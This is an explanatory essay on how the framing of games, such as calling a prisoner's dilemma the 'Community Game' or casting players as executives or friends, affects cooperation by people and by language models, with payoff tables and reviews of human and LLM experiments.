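# Do language model agents respond to payoffs or to the story told about them?

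## Games, payoffs and descriptions: the basic concepts

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what someone else decides. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are the numbers each player receives for every combination of actions. A game defined this way has no story, but an experimenter has to use words to present it to a person or to a language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written instructions). Two experimenters can use very different words for the same payoffs. This wording is called the game's frame, and it consists of the game's name, its setting, the players' roles and the names of the actions. Experimenters have known for decades that people's choices can change with the frame. More recently, they have begun to study whether the same is true of language models, which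 companies now use as agents that buy, negotiate and plan.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave three models the same game inside several stories. In one story, the model is the chief executive of a firm and meets the chief executive of another, and the options C and D are business strategies. In another, the model meets a friend, and C and D are codes of conduct. In both stories, the players meet only once, and each picks C or D without talking first or knowing the other's pick. The payoffs are also the same. If both players choose C, each earns 5 points. If both choose D, each earns 3. If they choose differently, the one who chose D earns 10 and the one who chose C earns 2.

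This is a prisoner's dilemma. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. By convention, R (reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, and here T = 10, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2.

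If the other executive chooses C, then D earns 10 points and C earns 5. If the other chooses D, then D earns 3 and C earns 2. D earns more either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates C. If both players reason like this, both defect and get 3 points, though they could have had 5 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. A player who switched to C would drop from 3 points to 2. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switched to D would rise from 5 points to 10.

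The Prisoner's Dilemma is older than the story that gave it its name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. The encyclopedia's own alternative story, in which two people decide whether to swap caps, illustrates the game just as well.

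### Four games from the same four numbers

Lorè and Heydari made three more games by moving the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2 between the letters.

| Game | Ordering | T, R, P, S | Best reply to C | Best reply to D | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 10, 5, 3, 2 | D | D | both defect |
| Snowdrift (or Chicken) | T > R > S > P | 10, 5, 2, 3 | D | C | one cooperates, the other defects |
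| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 5, 10, 3, 2 | C | D | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's Delight (or Harmony) | R > T > S > P | 5, 10, 2, 3 | C | C | both cooperate |

Two comparisons distinguish the games in the table. Whether T or R is larger decides the best reply to a cooperator, and whether P or S is larger decides the best reply to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma and Prisoner's Delight, both replies are the same, so a player who wants points can ignore what the other does. In Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, the best action depends on what the other is likely to do. Let q be the probability that the other cooperates. In this Stag Hunt, C earns 10q + 2(1 − q) on average and D earns 5q + 3(1 − q), so C is better when q is above 1/6. In this Snowdrift game, the threshold is also 1/6, but C is better below it. Anything that moves a player's estimate of q across the threshold should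 change the player's choice, and a story about the other player might well do that.

Prisoner's dilemmas also differ among themselves. The K index, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967, condenses the payoffs into one number between 0 and 1:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The numerator is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. For both the executives and the friends, K = (5 − 3) / (10 − 2) = 0.25. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had people play eight games with K between 0.13 and 0.59. The example is towards the low end of that range, and participants cooperated less when K was lower. A line fitted to the average cooperation rates rises by about 0.31 per unit of K, so an increase from 0.25 to 0.50 would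 correspond to roughly eight more cooperators in every hundred people.

K is a rough summary. A game with T = 10, R = 9, P = 7 and S = 2 also has K = 0.25, but there defecting against a cooperator gains only 1 point and defecting against a defector gains 5. In the example game, these gains are reversed. Many experimenters also require 2R to be larger than T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the highest combined score. The example game doesn't meet this condition, since 2R is 10 and T + S is 12. If both players cooperated with probability 3/4, each deciding independently, each would expect 5.25 points, slightly more than the 5 from certain cooperation. The game is still a dilemma because defection still dominates, but not every defection in it is a loss to the pair.

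### When two descriptions give the same game

The executives and the friends face the same table of numbers. To make "the same" exact, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, use relabelling maps. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two players' sets of actions and uᵢ(a₁, a₂) for player i's payoff when the players choose a₁ and a₂. A new description has its own action names and its own payoffs u′ᵢ. It preserves the payoffs if there are one-to-one maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, from each player's old actions onto that player's new ones, such that for both players and every pair of actions

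u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

A new description of a game is a payoff-preserving redescription if neither player gains or loses an action and all the payoffs stay the same. For instance, if C is renamed "blue" and D "red" in the example, blue against blue must still give each player 5, red against blue must give 10 to red and 2 to blue, and red against red must give each player 3. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) uses a more general definition from earlier work, which also allows the players to swap roles.

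Each equilibrium of the old game corresponds to an equilibrium of the new one, a standard lemma that appears, for instance, in *Strong isomorphism in Marinatto-Weber type quantum games* (2017). Every switch of action in the new game corresponds to a switch in the old game with the same payoffs before and after, so a switch can be profitable in the new game only if it was profitable in the old one.

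Game theorists often use a looser definition, under which two games are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) describes the versions of this definition. Under the definition above, either change is a change of payoffs, because the player reads different numbers. The distinction matters in practice for language models, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling alone shifted cooperation by up to 0.636.

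### Four things that people call framing

Framing is simply the way someone describes a game to its players, and researchers use the word for several quite different manipulations.

The smallest change to a game's description is a change of name. The experimenter calls a prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" for some participants and the "Wall Street Game" for others, and changes nothing else. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups is then a label effect.

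The social setting combines who the players are, how they know each other, and what their meeting is about. The executives and the friends differ in their social setting.

An experimenter can also rename the actions. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can turn it down, leaving both with nothing. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which turning down the offer was called either "rejecting the proposer's offer" or "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money was the same in both versions, but people turned down low offers more often when doing so was called rejection. *The power of moral words* (2019) links a similar effect in a simpler money-dividing game to moral judgement. The names changed how good or bad the actions seemed, and people's choices changed accordingly.

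Finally, give-or-take wording changes the apparent starting point. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010) call this valence framing, to distinguish it from label framing, which changes only a name. Their game has three players with 20 units of money each and a common account, whose contents the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and shares out equally. Players can start with the money and contribute to the account, or the money can start in the account and players can withdraw it. Contributing 5 units is equivalent to withdrawing 15, so the relabelling map is easy to write down. In repeated play, people commonly leave more in the account when the wording is about giving.

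Presenting a game as a bare table of numbers doesn't rule out the influence of a story. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) points out that people who get no label may connect the game with a familiar situation on their own. For language models, the numbers themselves seem to act partly as a cue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on games, includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story. In these, models chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken raised equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, because a model given a story without numbers has to guess the payoffs and may guess wrong.

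The executive and friend versions also differ in more than wording, because both players' goals change. Lorè and Heydari told the executive that the "ultimate goal" was the largest profit for the firm, in points. They told the friend that it was to pick the code most beneficial to the friendship and closest to the player's own values, on "a subjective score in points", and that the other friend wanted the same. One can still defend the pair as a redescription if the points already measure what is good for the friendship, since D then does better by that measure too and a literal reader should defect. But friendships don't usually benefit from betrayal, so a reader could fairly conclude that the points leave something out. A gap between the two versions is therefore evidence about wording and goal together. An experimenter who wanted to isolate the effect of the relationship would keep the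 stated goal fixed and change only who the players are.

### Two separate sensitivities

Payoff-sensitivity is how much an agent's choices change when the payoffs change and the words stay the same. Framing-sensitivity is how much they change when the words change and the payoffs stay the same. These are separate quantities, so an agent that responds more to the framing need not respond less to the payoffs. For example, the prisoner's dilemma and Prisoner's Delight have opposite dominant actions, and each can be described as a meeting of executives or as a talk between friends. Four kinds of clear-cut agents would act as follows.

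| | Ignores the frame | Responds to the frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the payoffs** | Does the same in all four versions, for instance always defects | Defects among executives and cooperates among friends, in both games |
| **Responds to the payoffs** | Defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in Prisoner's Delight, in both settings | Cooperates in Prisoner's Delight in both settings, and in the prisoner's dilemma only among friends |

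The payoffs are enough to predict an agent that responds only to them. If an agent responds only to the frame, the story is enough, and raising a reward or a penalty will not change its behaviour. An agent that responds to neither is easy to predict from its habits but hard to steer. Predicting an agent that responds to both takes the payoffs and the story, and often knowledge of how they combine. In the table, for example, changing the payoffs alters the agent's behaviour among executives but not among friends. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one influence depends on the other.

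A single observation can't distinguish these agents. As described here, all four defect when they are executives in a prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the story isn't enough either, since an agent that makes the same choice each time may be following the payoffs or ignoring them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues make this point about their own measure of robustness, on which a model can score well by ignoring the game entirely.

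An experiment that tests whether an agent follows its incentives has to include games in which the best action changes. Within the prisoner's dilemma, defection always dominates, so a player who wants only points defects at both K = 0.1 and K = 0.9 and would look insensitive to payoffs. The people in the study by Gächter and colleagues would look sensitive to payoffs, since they cooperated more as K rose, but they did so because they were weighing something besides their own earnings.

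### Why the words might matter to a sensible player

In a standard model, a player's utility is a function from combinations of actions to numbers. Dufwenberg and colleagues write it as uᵢ: A → ℝ, where A is the set of all combinations of actions and ℝ is the real numbers. The game's name is not an input to this function. If two descriptions have the same actions and payoffs, they also have the same best replies and equilibria, which is why the model predicts no framing effect.

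The argument has a gap when a game has several equilibria, because the theory doesn't settle which one the players will reach. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a Stag Hunt in which two players get 9 each if both choose a, and 7 each if both choose b. A player who chooses a alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8. A player does better by choosing a only if the other is more than 7/8 likely to choose it too. If the game is called "let's-get-9" in one room and "let's-get-7" in another, players could quite reasonably choose a in the first room and b in the second, because both read the name and each knows that the other has read it. This is the belief route, in which the frame changes behaviour by changing what a player expects the other to do.

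In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only points should defect whatever they expect the other player to do. Expectations can change the best choice for a player who feels bad about exploiting a cooperator. Suppose that feeling is as bad as losing 6 points. In the example game, T is then worth 4 to that player instead of 10, so they rank the outcomes as in a Stag Hunt, and cooperating is the better choice whenever the other player is more than half likely to cooperate. Being told that the other player is a friend is therefore relevant to their decision.

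Words can also change what a player wants or thinks is proper, regardless of what it expects of others. This is the preference route. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) surveys models in which utility depends on both the outcome and how a person describes it. Whether such preferences are reasonable is debatable, but a player who has them isn't making a calculation error.

Some responses to wording can't be justified in this way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models put too much probability on the action labelled A, and that they still did so when the researchers switched the order of the options. Labelling an action A instead of B gives no information about the other player and no reason to want a different outcome.

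## People playing the Community Game and the Wall Street Game

Psychologists began rewording the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. Morton Deutsch told some players to think of themselves as partners who cared about each other's welfare, and told others that their only motivation should be to win money for themselves. The instructions affected players' choices. But Mollerstrom (2013) points out in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* that these instructions were heavily loaded. They changed the players' goals as well as the description of the game, much as Lorè and Heydari did with their executives and friends. Later researchers tried lighter changes. Eiser and Bhavnani found in 1974 that people cooperated more when the game represented an international negotiation than a business deal. Others changed only the game's name.

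### Seven rounds under two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross published the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play in 2004, though their results had circulated since the early 1990s. They had 48 male American college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with the same partner throughout. Half heard it called the "Community Game" and half the "Wall Street Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to figures collected in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023).

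The researchers also wanted to compare the influence of the name with that of personality, so they chose students whom acquaintances had judged likely to cooperate or likely to defect. The two groups behaved alike, and the name of the game predicted the students' choices better than their reputations did.

A second experiment gave the same result with 40 trainee pilots in Israel, who played either the "Kommuna Game" or the "Bursa Game" (a bursa is a stock exchange). The pilots' flying instructors couldn't pick out the cooperators either. They also underestimated the effect of the name, though accounts differ on how badly. Mollerstrom reports that their average forecasts were the same for both games. *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), a blog summary of the experiments, reports that the forecasts differed by 15 to 20 points, compared with an actual first-round gap of 30 to 40 points or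 more. The trainees expected more cooperation in the Kommuna Game.

The cause of the gap is hard to identify because the game had seven rounds. Even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate early on, since a partner who sees a defection may retaliate later. The name could have changed how kind the players felt, what they expected their partner to do in the first round, or what they expected in later rounds. Trainees who thought that their partner would start by cooperating were relatively likely to cooperate in the Kommuna Game, but not in the Bursa Game. If the game had only one round, this would suggest that the name had changed what they wanted to do with a cooperative partner, but over seven rounds they may simply have expected a Bursa partner to defect later.

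### Later tests of the label effect

Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar (2012) removed the later rounds. Swedish students played just one round, for real money, with an anonymous partner in another room. The instructions called the actions A and B and the game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 5. The K index of this game is (50 − 20) / (80 − 5) = 0.40.

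Under the Community name, 44.9% of the students cooperated, compared with 26.4% under the Stock Market name. The test statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 6 to 31 percentage points for the true difference, so this is good evidence of a label effect, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Other experiments have given weaker results. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020) found a smaller gap in the same direction, while De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) found slightly less cooperation in a "Community" game than in a "Banker" game. Rege and Telle (2004), Brandts and Schwieren (2009), Eriksson and Strimling, and Tsikas (2018) used public goods games, which have a common account, as Dufwenberg and colleagues did. None of these four studies found a difference significant at the 5% level. The table gives figures from the review by Bernold and colleagues.

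| Study | Game | Participants | Names compared | Difference in cooperation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman, Samuels and Ross | Two players, 7 rounds | 48 | Community / Wall Street | +34.6 |
| Mollerstrom and co-authors | Two players, 1 round | 448, about half of them in this comparison | Community / Stock Market | +18.5 |
| Columbus, Münich and Gerpott | Two players, 1 round | 204 | Community / Stock Exchange | +10.7 |
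| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | Two players, 1 round | 52 | Community / Banker | −8.9 |
| Rege and Telle | Groups of 10, 1 round | 40 | Community / no label | +20.7 |
| Eriksson and Strimling | Groups of 4, 1 round | 528 | Teamwork / Paying Taxes | +8.7 |
| Brandts and Schwieren | Groups of 4, 1 round | 93 | Community / Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| Tsikas | Groups of 4, 1 round | 95 | Tax Avoidance / no label | −2 |

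Some of these null results are weaker evidence against a label effect than they appear. Rege and Telle's estimate is larger than Mollerstrom's, but with only 40 people it was not statistically significant. Comparing a named game with an unlabelled one also tests something different from comparing two names. Engel and Rand (2014) found that people given a neutral version of the prisoner's dilemma behaved like those given a cooperative version, and that both groups cooperated more than people given a competitive one. If people already treat an unlabelled game as cooperative, adding the word "community" will have little effect, even though "Wall Street" would lower cooperation.

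The word "community" does not reliably make people more generous. Dufwenberg and colleagues failed to find the expected increase under a community label, which Mollerstrom attributes to the participants' low opinion of their own community. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people played a repeated game in which some moved first and others followed, and they contributed significantly more when it was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what the players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. The effect of the word "community" seems to depend on how people think members of a community behave, as the belief route would predict.

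### Removing the need to guess

We can write out the two routes using the payoffs of the Swedish game. Suppose a player values one krona for the other player as much as α kronor of their own. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 30 kronor (50 instead of 80) and gives the other player 45 more (50 instead of 5), so it's worth doing if 45α > 30, or α > 2/3. Cooperating with a defector costs 15 kronor and gives the other player 60 more, so α only has to be above 1/4.

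If the name "Community Game" works by changing players' preferences, it raises α. A player whose α rises above 2/3 will cooperate regardless of what they expect the other player to do.

On the belief route α stays the same, but people's willingness to cooperate depends on what others do. The model that Mollerstrom and co-authors prefer has two types of player. Egoists care only about their own money. Conditional altruists also care about the other player's money, provided that the other is an altruist too and doesn't end up ahead. Suppose that a share p of the players are conditional altruists and that all of them cooperate. Cooperating is then the best choice for each altruist if

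p(3α − 1) ≥ 1.

With α = 1, this means at least half of the players must be altruists. But if the altruists all expect one another to defect, defecting is best for them too. They are effectively playing a Stag Hunt, and the game's name can help them guess what the others will choose.

The two explanations for the name's effect predict different behavior when players move in turn, because the second mover already knows what the first mover did. If the Community name makes people care more about others, second movers should still repay cooperation more often under that name. If the name only affects players' guesses about what others will do, it should make no difference to second movers.

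Mollerstrom and co-authors tested this with 272 students. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible first move. They repaid cooperation at almost exactly the same rate under both names, and the difference after a defection was also small and insignificant. First movers didn't respond to the name either. This also fits the belief route, because a first mover can expect a conditional cooperator to repay cooperation without using the name as a guide.

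In an earlier experiment, the researchers let only one person in each pair choose. A computer chose for the other person, who received money without knowing about the game. The player who chose knew that the computer would cooperate as often as real players had in the game of the same name, but not how often that was. Of these players, 28.7% cooperated in the Community Game and 26.8% in the Stock Market Game.

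This result is hard to explain by the preference route, because real money was still at stake for the other person. It is also hard to explain by the simplest version of the belief route. The computer copied human players, so anyone who expected more cooperation from people in the Community Game should have expected more from the computer too. The two-type model can explain the result because its altruists care which type the other person is. When a computer chooses, an egoist may be the one who benefits from cooperation, and an altruist may be the one who suffers from defection. With α = 1, the share of altruists needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises from one half to more than four fifths.

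Another possible explanation was that people cooperate in a Community Game to look good. To test this, an experiment had 137 students make a choice for a passive partner who could see both the game and the choice. The label effect was still absent, and students cooperated slightly less in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game.

There are reasons to be careful with these null results. The claim that the label effect shrank when a computer chose rests on a one-sided test with p = 0.028, and a two-sided test would just miss the 5% level. The sequential experiment used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics. In the original simultaneous game, the label effect among students there was 13.9 points, smaller than in the full sample. With about 136 second movers divided between two names, the margin of error is roughly 16 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a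 13.9-point effect. It also took place in 2009, and the authors suggest that public anger at bankers after the financial crisis may have changed how students reacted to the words "stock market".

### Giving and taking

Other evidence for the belief route comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other can't do anything. Because the dictator has no action to predict, a label that works only through such predictions should have no effect. A label that makes people care more or less about others should still change how much they give. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, tried social labels in this game and found no significant effect on generosity.

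Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner’s dilemma but not in the dictator game*, made the same comparison with give-or-take wording. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players started with 100 units of experimental money and could choose any degree of cooperation. In the give version, player i transferred an amount gᵢ to the other player, and the experimenters doubled it. In the take version, player i transferred an amount tᵢ from the other player to themselves, and the experimenters doubled whatever remained. The payoffs were

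give: πᵢ = 100 − gᵢ + 2gⱼ

take: πᵢ = tᵢ + 2(100 − tⱼ).

Replacing each t with 100 − g turns the second formula into the first. Giving 30 is therefore the same action as taking 70, and the two versions describe the same game with the same payoffs. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take" and changed only the direction of the transfer.

The 106 participants cooperated more than twice as much in the give version. They also expected more cooperation from the other player, and those who expected more cooperated more. In a dictator game with the same two wordings, 96 dictators were about equally generous in both. The estimated effect of the wording was −3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 18. The effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which was −36 points in the same kind of regression, is well outside that range.

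So the wording mattered when people had to predict someone else's choice and had little or no effect when they didn't. The players' reported expectations are weaker evidence than this contrast, because Goerg and colleagues asked about them after the players had chosen. People who have just taken a stranger's money may prefer to believe that the stranger did the same.

### Words that change what people want

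Some dictators do respond to the wording. Capraro and Vanzo used a version with only two options, in which the dictator could keep 50 cents or give it all to the other person. As Goerg and colleagues describe the results, people were more generous when the instructions presented the choice as stealing or taking than when they presented it as giving or donating. The recipient couldn't act, so the words can't have changed the dictator's prediction of what the recipient would do. Researchers have found similar effects in a game where one person chooses between equal and efficient payoffs for three people. Calling an option "fair", for instance, changed how many people chose it.

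Differences in wording may explain why these results don't match the null results. "Community Game" names the whole situation and implies no judgement of either action, and Goerg and colleagues deliberately kept their wording bland. "Steal" implies a judgement of one particular action, and people who don't want to be thieves have a reason to avoid it even when nobody else has a move. On this reading, names of games work mainly by the belief route, and morally loaded names of actions work at least partly by the preference route. This remains a conjecture because no single experiment has tested both kinds of wording in both kinds of game.

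*Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) provides some support for it. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of 20 partners, who were really computer programs. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B". After each round they saw what the partner had done and could pay to reduce the partner's earnings. In the researchers' example, a participant pays 3 cents and the partner loses 30. Participants were more likely to punish defectors when the buttons carried the moral words. By then they knew the partner's choice and would never meet that partner again, so a change in expectations about the partner can't easily explain why they spent more money on punishment.

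There is also evidence that the game's name doesn't affect behavior only through people's beliefs. Bernold and colleagues had 188 people in Zurich play public goods games in groups of four. Each person had 20 points, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. The session was called "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game".

In a single round, the game's name made no significant difference. People contributed 11.2 points on average in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, and they expected similar contributions from others in both games. The researchers then asked everyone what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group, which takes expectations out of the decision. The Wall Street players offered more than the Community players. The difference was just significant (p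 = 0.041), but it was one of six comparisons and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so it could well be chance.

People contributed more under the Community name, the usual result, only when they played ten rounds with new groups each time. Contributions averaged 11.2 points under the Community name, 8.3 under the neutral name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name. The Community and Wall Street players started with nearly identical expectations of what others would contribute (11.0 and 11.2 points), and their first contributions weren't significantly different. Their expectations diverged only after they had begun to see what others were contributing, whereas if the name worked simply by changing beliefs, expectations should have differed from the start.

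Most of the gap came from people who already cared about others. Before the games, participants answered 15 questions about dividing money with a stranger, which measured how much weight they placed on another person's payoff. Their scores were about the same in the Community and Wall Street sessions, consistent with the null results from dictator games. But in the single-round game, the scores correlated with contributions at 0.64 under the Community name and 0.21 under the Wall Street name. In the last round of the repeated game, the more prosocial half of the players contributed 67% of their points under the Community name and 28.5% under the Wall Street name. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name made kind people more likely to act on their kindness rather than making people kinder, an explanation that doesn't fit neatly into either route.

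The p-value of 0.001 overstates the strength of the evidence from the repeated game. The researchers ran only two sessions under each name and shuffled people into new groups within each session. One unusually generous session, in which players encouraged one another, could have produced much of the difference.

The routes can also overlap. Some people dislike letting others down, so what they want to do depends on what they think the other person expects. For them, a name that changes beliefs also changes motivation. Game theorists call games with such players psychological games. Because of this overlap, the leadership study had to control for beliefs about beliefs. A dictator could also want to avoid letting the recipient down, even though the recipient can't act.

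### How people respond to the payoffs

The weight α can also explain why people cooperate more when K is higher. In terms of the four payoffs, a player who values the other's money will cooperate with a cooperator if

α > (T − R) / (R − S),

and with a defector if

α > (P − S) / (T − P).

Suppose the Swedish experimenters had paid two cooperators 60 kronor each instead of 50. K would have risen from 0.40 to 0.53, and the α needed to cooperate with a cooperator would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.36. Everyone with an α between those two values would then have had a reason to reciprocate cooperation, even though their preferences hadn't changed and defection still earned more money.

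In repeated games, payoffs can also matter for purely strategic reasons. *Predicting Human Cooperation* notes that cooperation can be an equilibrium among sufficiently patient players, but defection remains one too. *Who cooperates in repeated games* reports an experiment in which the rate of cooperation varied across four sets of payoffs. The amount people gave in a separate dictator game did not vary across these sets, and it didn't predict whether they cooperated in the first round. The payoffs seem to have changed what people thought it wise to do with a partner they would meet again, rather than how generous they were.

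For a single round, we can roughly compare the effects of payoffs and names using the line that Gächter and colleagues fitted to their eight games. On that line, cooperation rises by about 14 percentage points over the whole range of K they tested, which is less than Mollerstrom's label effect of 18.5 points. According to the line, K would have to rise by about 0.60 to increase cooperation by 18.5 points, which in the Swedish game means going from 0.40 to the maximum of 1. The 10.7 points found by Columbus and colleagues would correspond to an increase in K of about 0.35.

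The comparison is crude because it combines different groups of people and because the line may not stay straight beyond a K of 0.59, where the data end. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number also leaves K unchanged, so none of this shows how people respond to larger stakes. The comparison still gives a human benchmark for sensitivity to payoffs and to labels. In one-shot games between two people, changing the game's name can matter about as much as a large change in the payoffs, although the name's effect is less dependable.

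The effect of a frame can also depend on the incentives. Mieth and colleagues found that moral names for the actions increased cooperation only when partners punished defection. In their other experiment, where partners couldn't punish, people cooperated about as much when the button read "I cheat" as when it read "B". An estimate of how strongly people respond to a frame may therefore hold only for the payoffs used to measure it.

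## Four games told as five social situations

In their 2023 experiment, Lorè and Heydari varied both the payoffs and the frame by combining their four games with five social settings, including the executives and the friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, so each model made 6,000 choices.

Every run used two messages. The system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, described the setting and the model's role. The user prompt, the message the model answers, listed the payoffs and asked for a choice between C and D. Because the two were separate, Lorè and Heydari could combine any setting with any game without rewriting either.

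| Setting | Who meets | Goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Chief executives of two firms | The largest profit for the firm |
| Diplomacy | Delegates of two nations | The greatest economic gains or geopolitical advantages |
| Team | Two colleagues who barely know each other | The best promotion opportunities for oneself |
| Environment | Heads of two leading companies, choosing an environmental policy | The company's interests and public image |
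| Friends | Two friends, choosing a code of conduct | The good of the friendship and a fit with one's own values |

The models had little room to reason before answering. The user prompt instructed them to think step by step but also required an answer of exactly one letter. Lorè and Heydari cut answers off at 50 tokens (short pieces of text) for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.8, so the same prompt could produce C in one run and D in the next. The results show how often the models chose each option when answering quickly, and a model that writes out its reasoning first might choose differently.

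### Executives and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2024) show their results as charts in the final, journal version of *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, and they share the underlying data only on request. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the charts and rounded them to whole numbers of runs out of 300. They didn't run the models again. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the cooperation rate among executives and the second is the rate among friends.

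| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7% → 32.3% | 0% → 98.7% | 3.3% → 91.3% |
| Snowdrift | 13.0% → 34.0% | 0% → 99.0% | 14.0% → 93.0% |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7% → 33.7% | 81.7% → 99.7% | 56.7% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0% → 43.3% | 100% → 100% | 86.0% → 100% |

With 300 runs, chance can move a rate by about 6 percentage points at most, and reading bars off a chart adds some error. Neither could produce the largest gaps in the table.

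GPT-4 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when cast as an executive, and almost always did when cast as a friend. In Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, it cooperated every time in both roles. Changing which action earned more therefore reversed GPT-4's choice as an executive but hardly affected its choice as a friend. In the experiments on people, the label changed cooperation by at most about 35 points, though those experiments changed only the game's name.

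LLaMa-2 followed the same pattern less sharply. GPT-3.5, by contrast, defected in most runs of every game, including four fifths of the runs of Prisoner's Delight among executives, where defecting can only lower a player's score. Switching from the prisoner's dilemma to Prisoner's Delight raised its cooperation rate among executives by 10 percentage points, less than half the effect of describing the players as friends instead of executives.

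The friends setting raised cooperation by 44 points, averaged over all three models and all four games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a headline figure of 31 because they multiplied every difference by 0.7 to test whether their conclusion would hold if the real effects were much smaller. That factor isn't an estimate of how badly they might have misread the charts.

### Did the models tell the games apart?

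Lorè and Heydari criticise GPT-4 for sorting the four games into two groups. Outside the friends setting, it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight. They credit LLaMa-2 with a finer understanding because, in most settings, it cooperated at a different rate in each game.

The criticism of GPT-4 seems too harsh. Suppose a player wants only points and, having no idea what the other player will do, assumes a 1/2 probability of cooperation. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points on average and defecting earns (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, so this player cooperates. In Snowdrift, cooperating earns (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 and defecting earns (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, so the player defects. The other two games have dominant actions, so the player ends up dividing the four games into the same two groups as GPT-4.

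GPT-4 might also have followed a much cruder rule, such as choosing whichever letter could earn 10 points. Lorè and Heydari observe that it cooperated when R was 10 and defected when T was 10. In all four games, the cruder rule gives the same answer as the calculation with q = 1/2, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A Stag Hunt with R = 10, T = 9, P = 8 and S = 0 could distinguish them, because the cruder rule would still pick C, but at q = 1/2 C earns only 5 points on average, against 8.5 for D.

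For Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, Lorè and Heydari also compared the models with the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other does equally well with either action. With these payoffs, each player cooperates one time in six in both games. GPT-3.5 came very close to this as an executive, cooperating 13.0% of the time in Snowdrift and 16.7% in Stag Hunt. But it cooperated about as rarely in Prisoner's Delight, so it probably matched the equilibrium by defecting most of the time in every game. The equilibrium is also an odd benchmark for Stag Hunt, because players who randomise this way average about 3.3 points each, when both could get 10 by cooperating.

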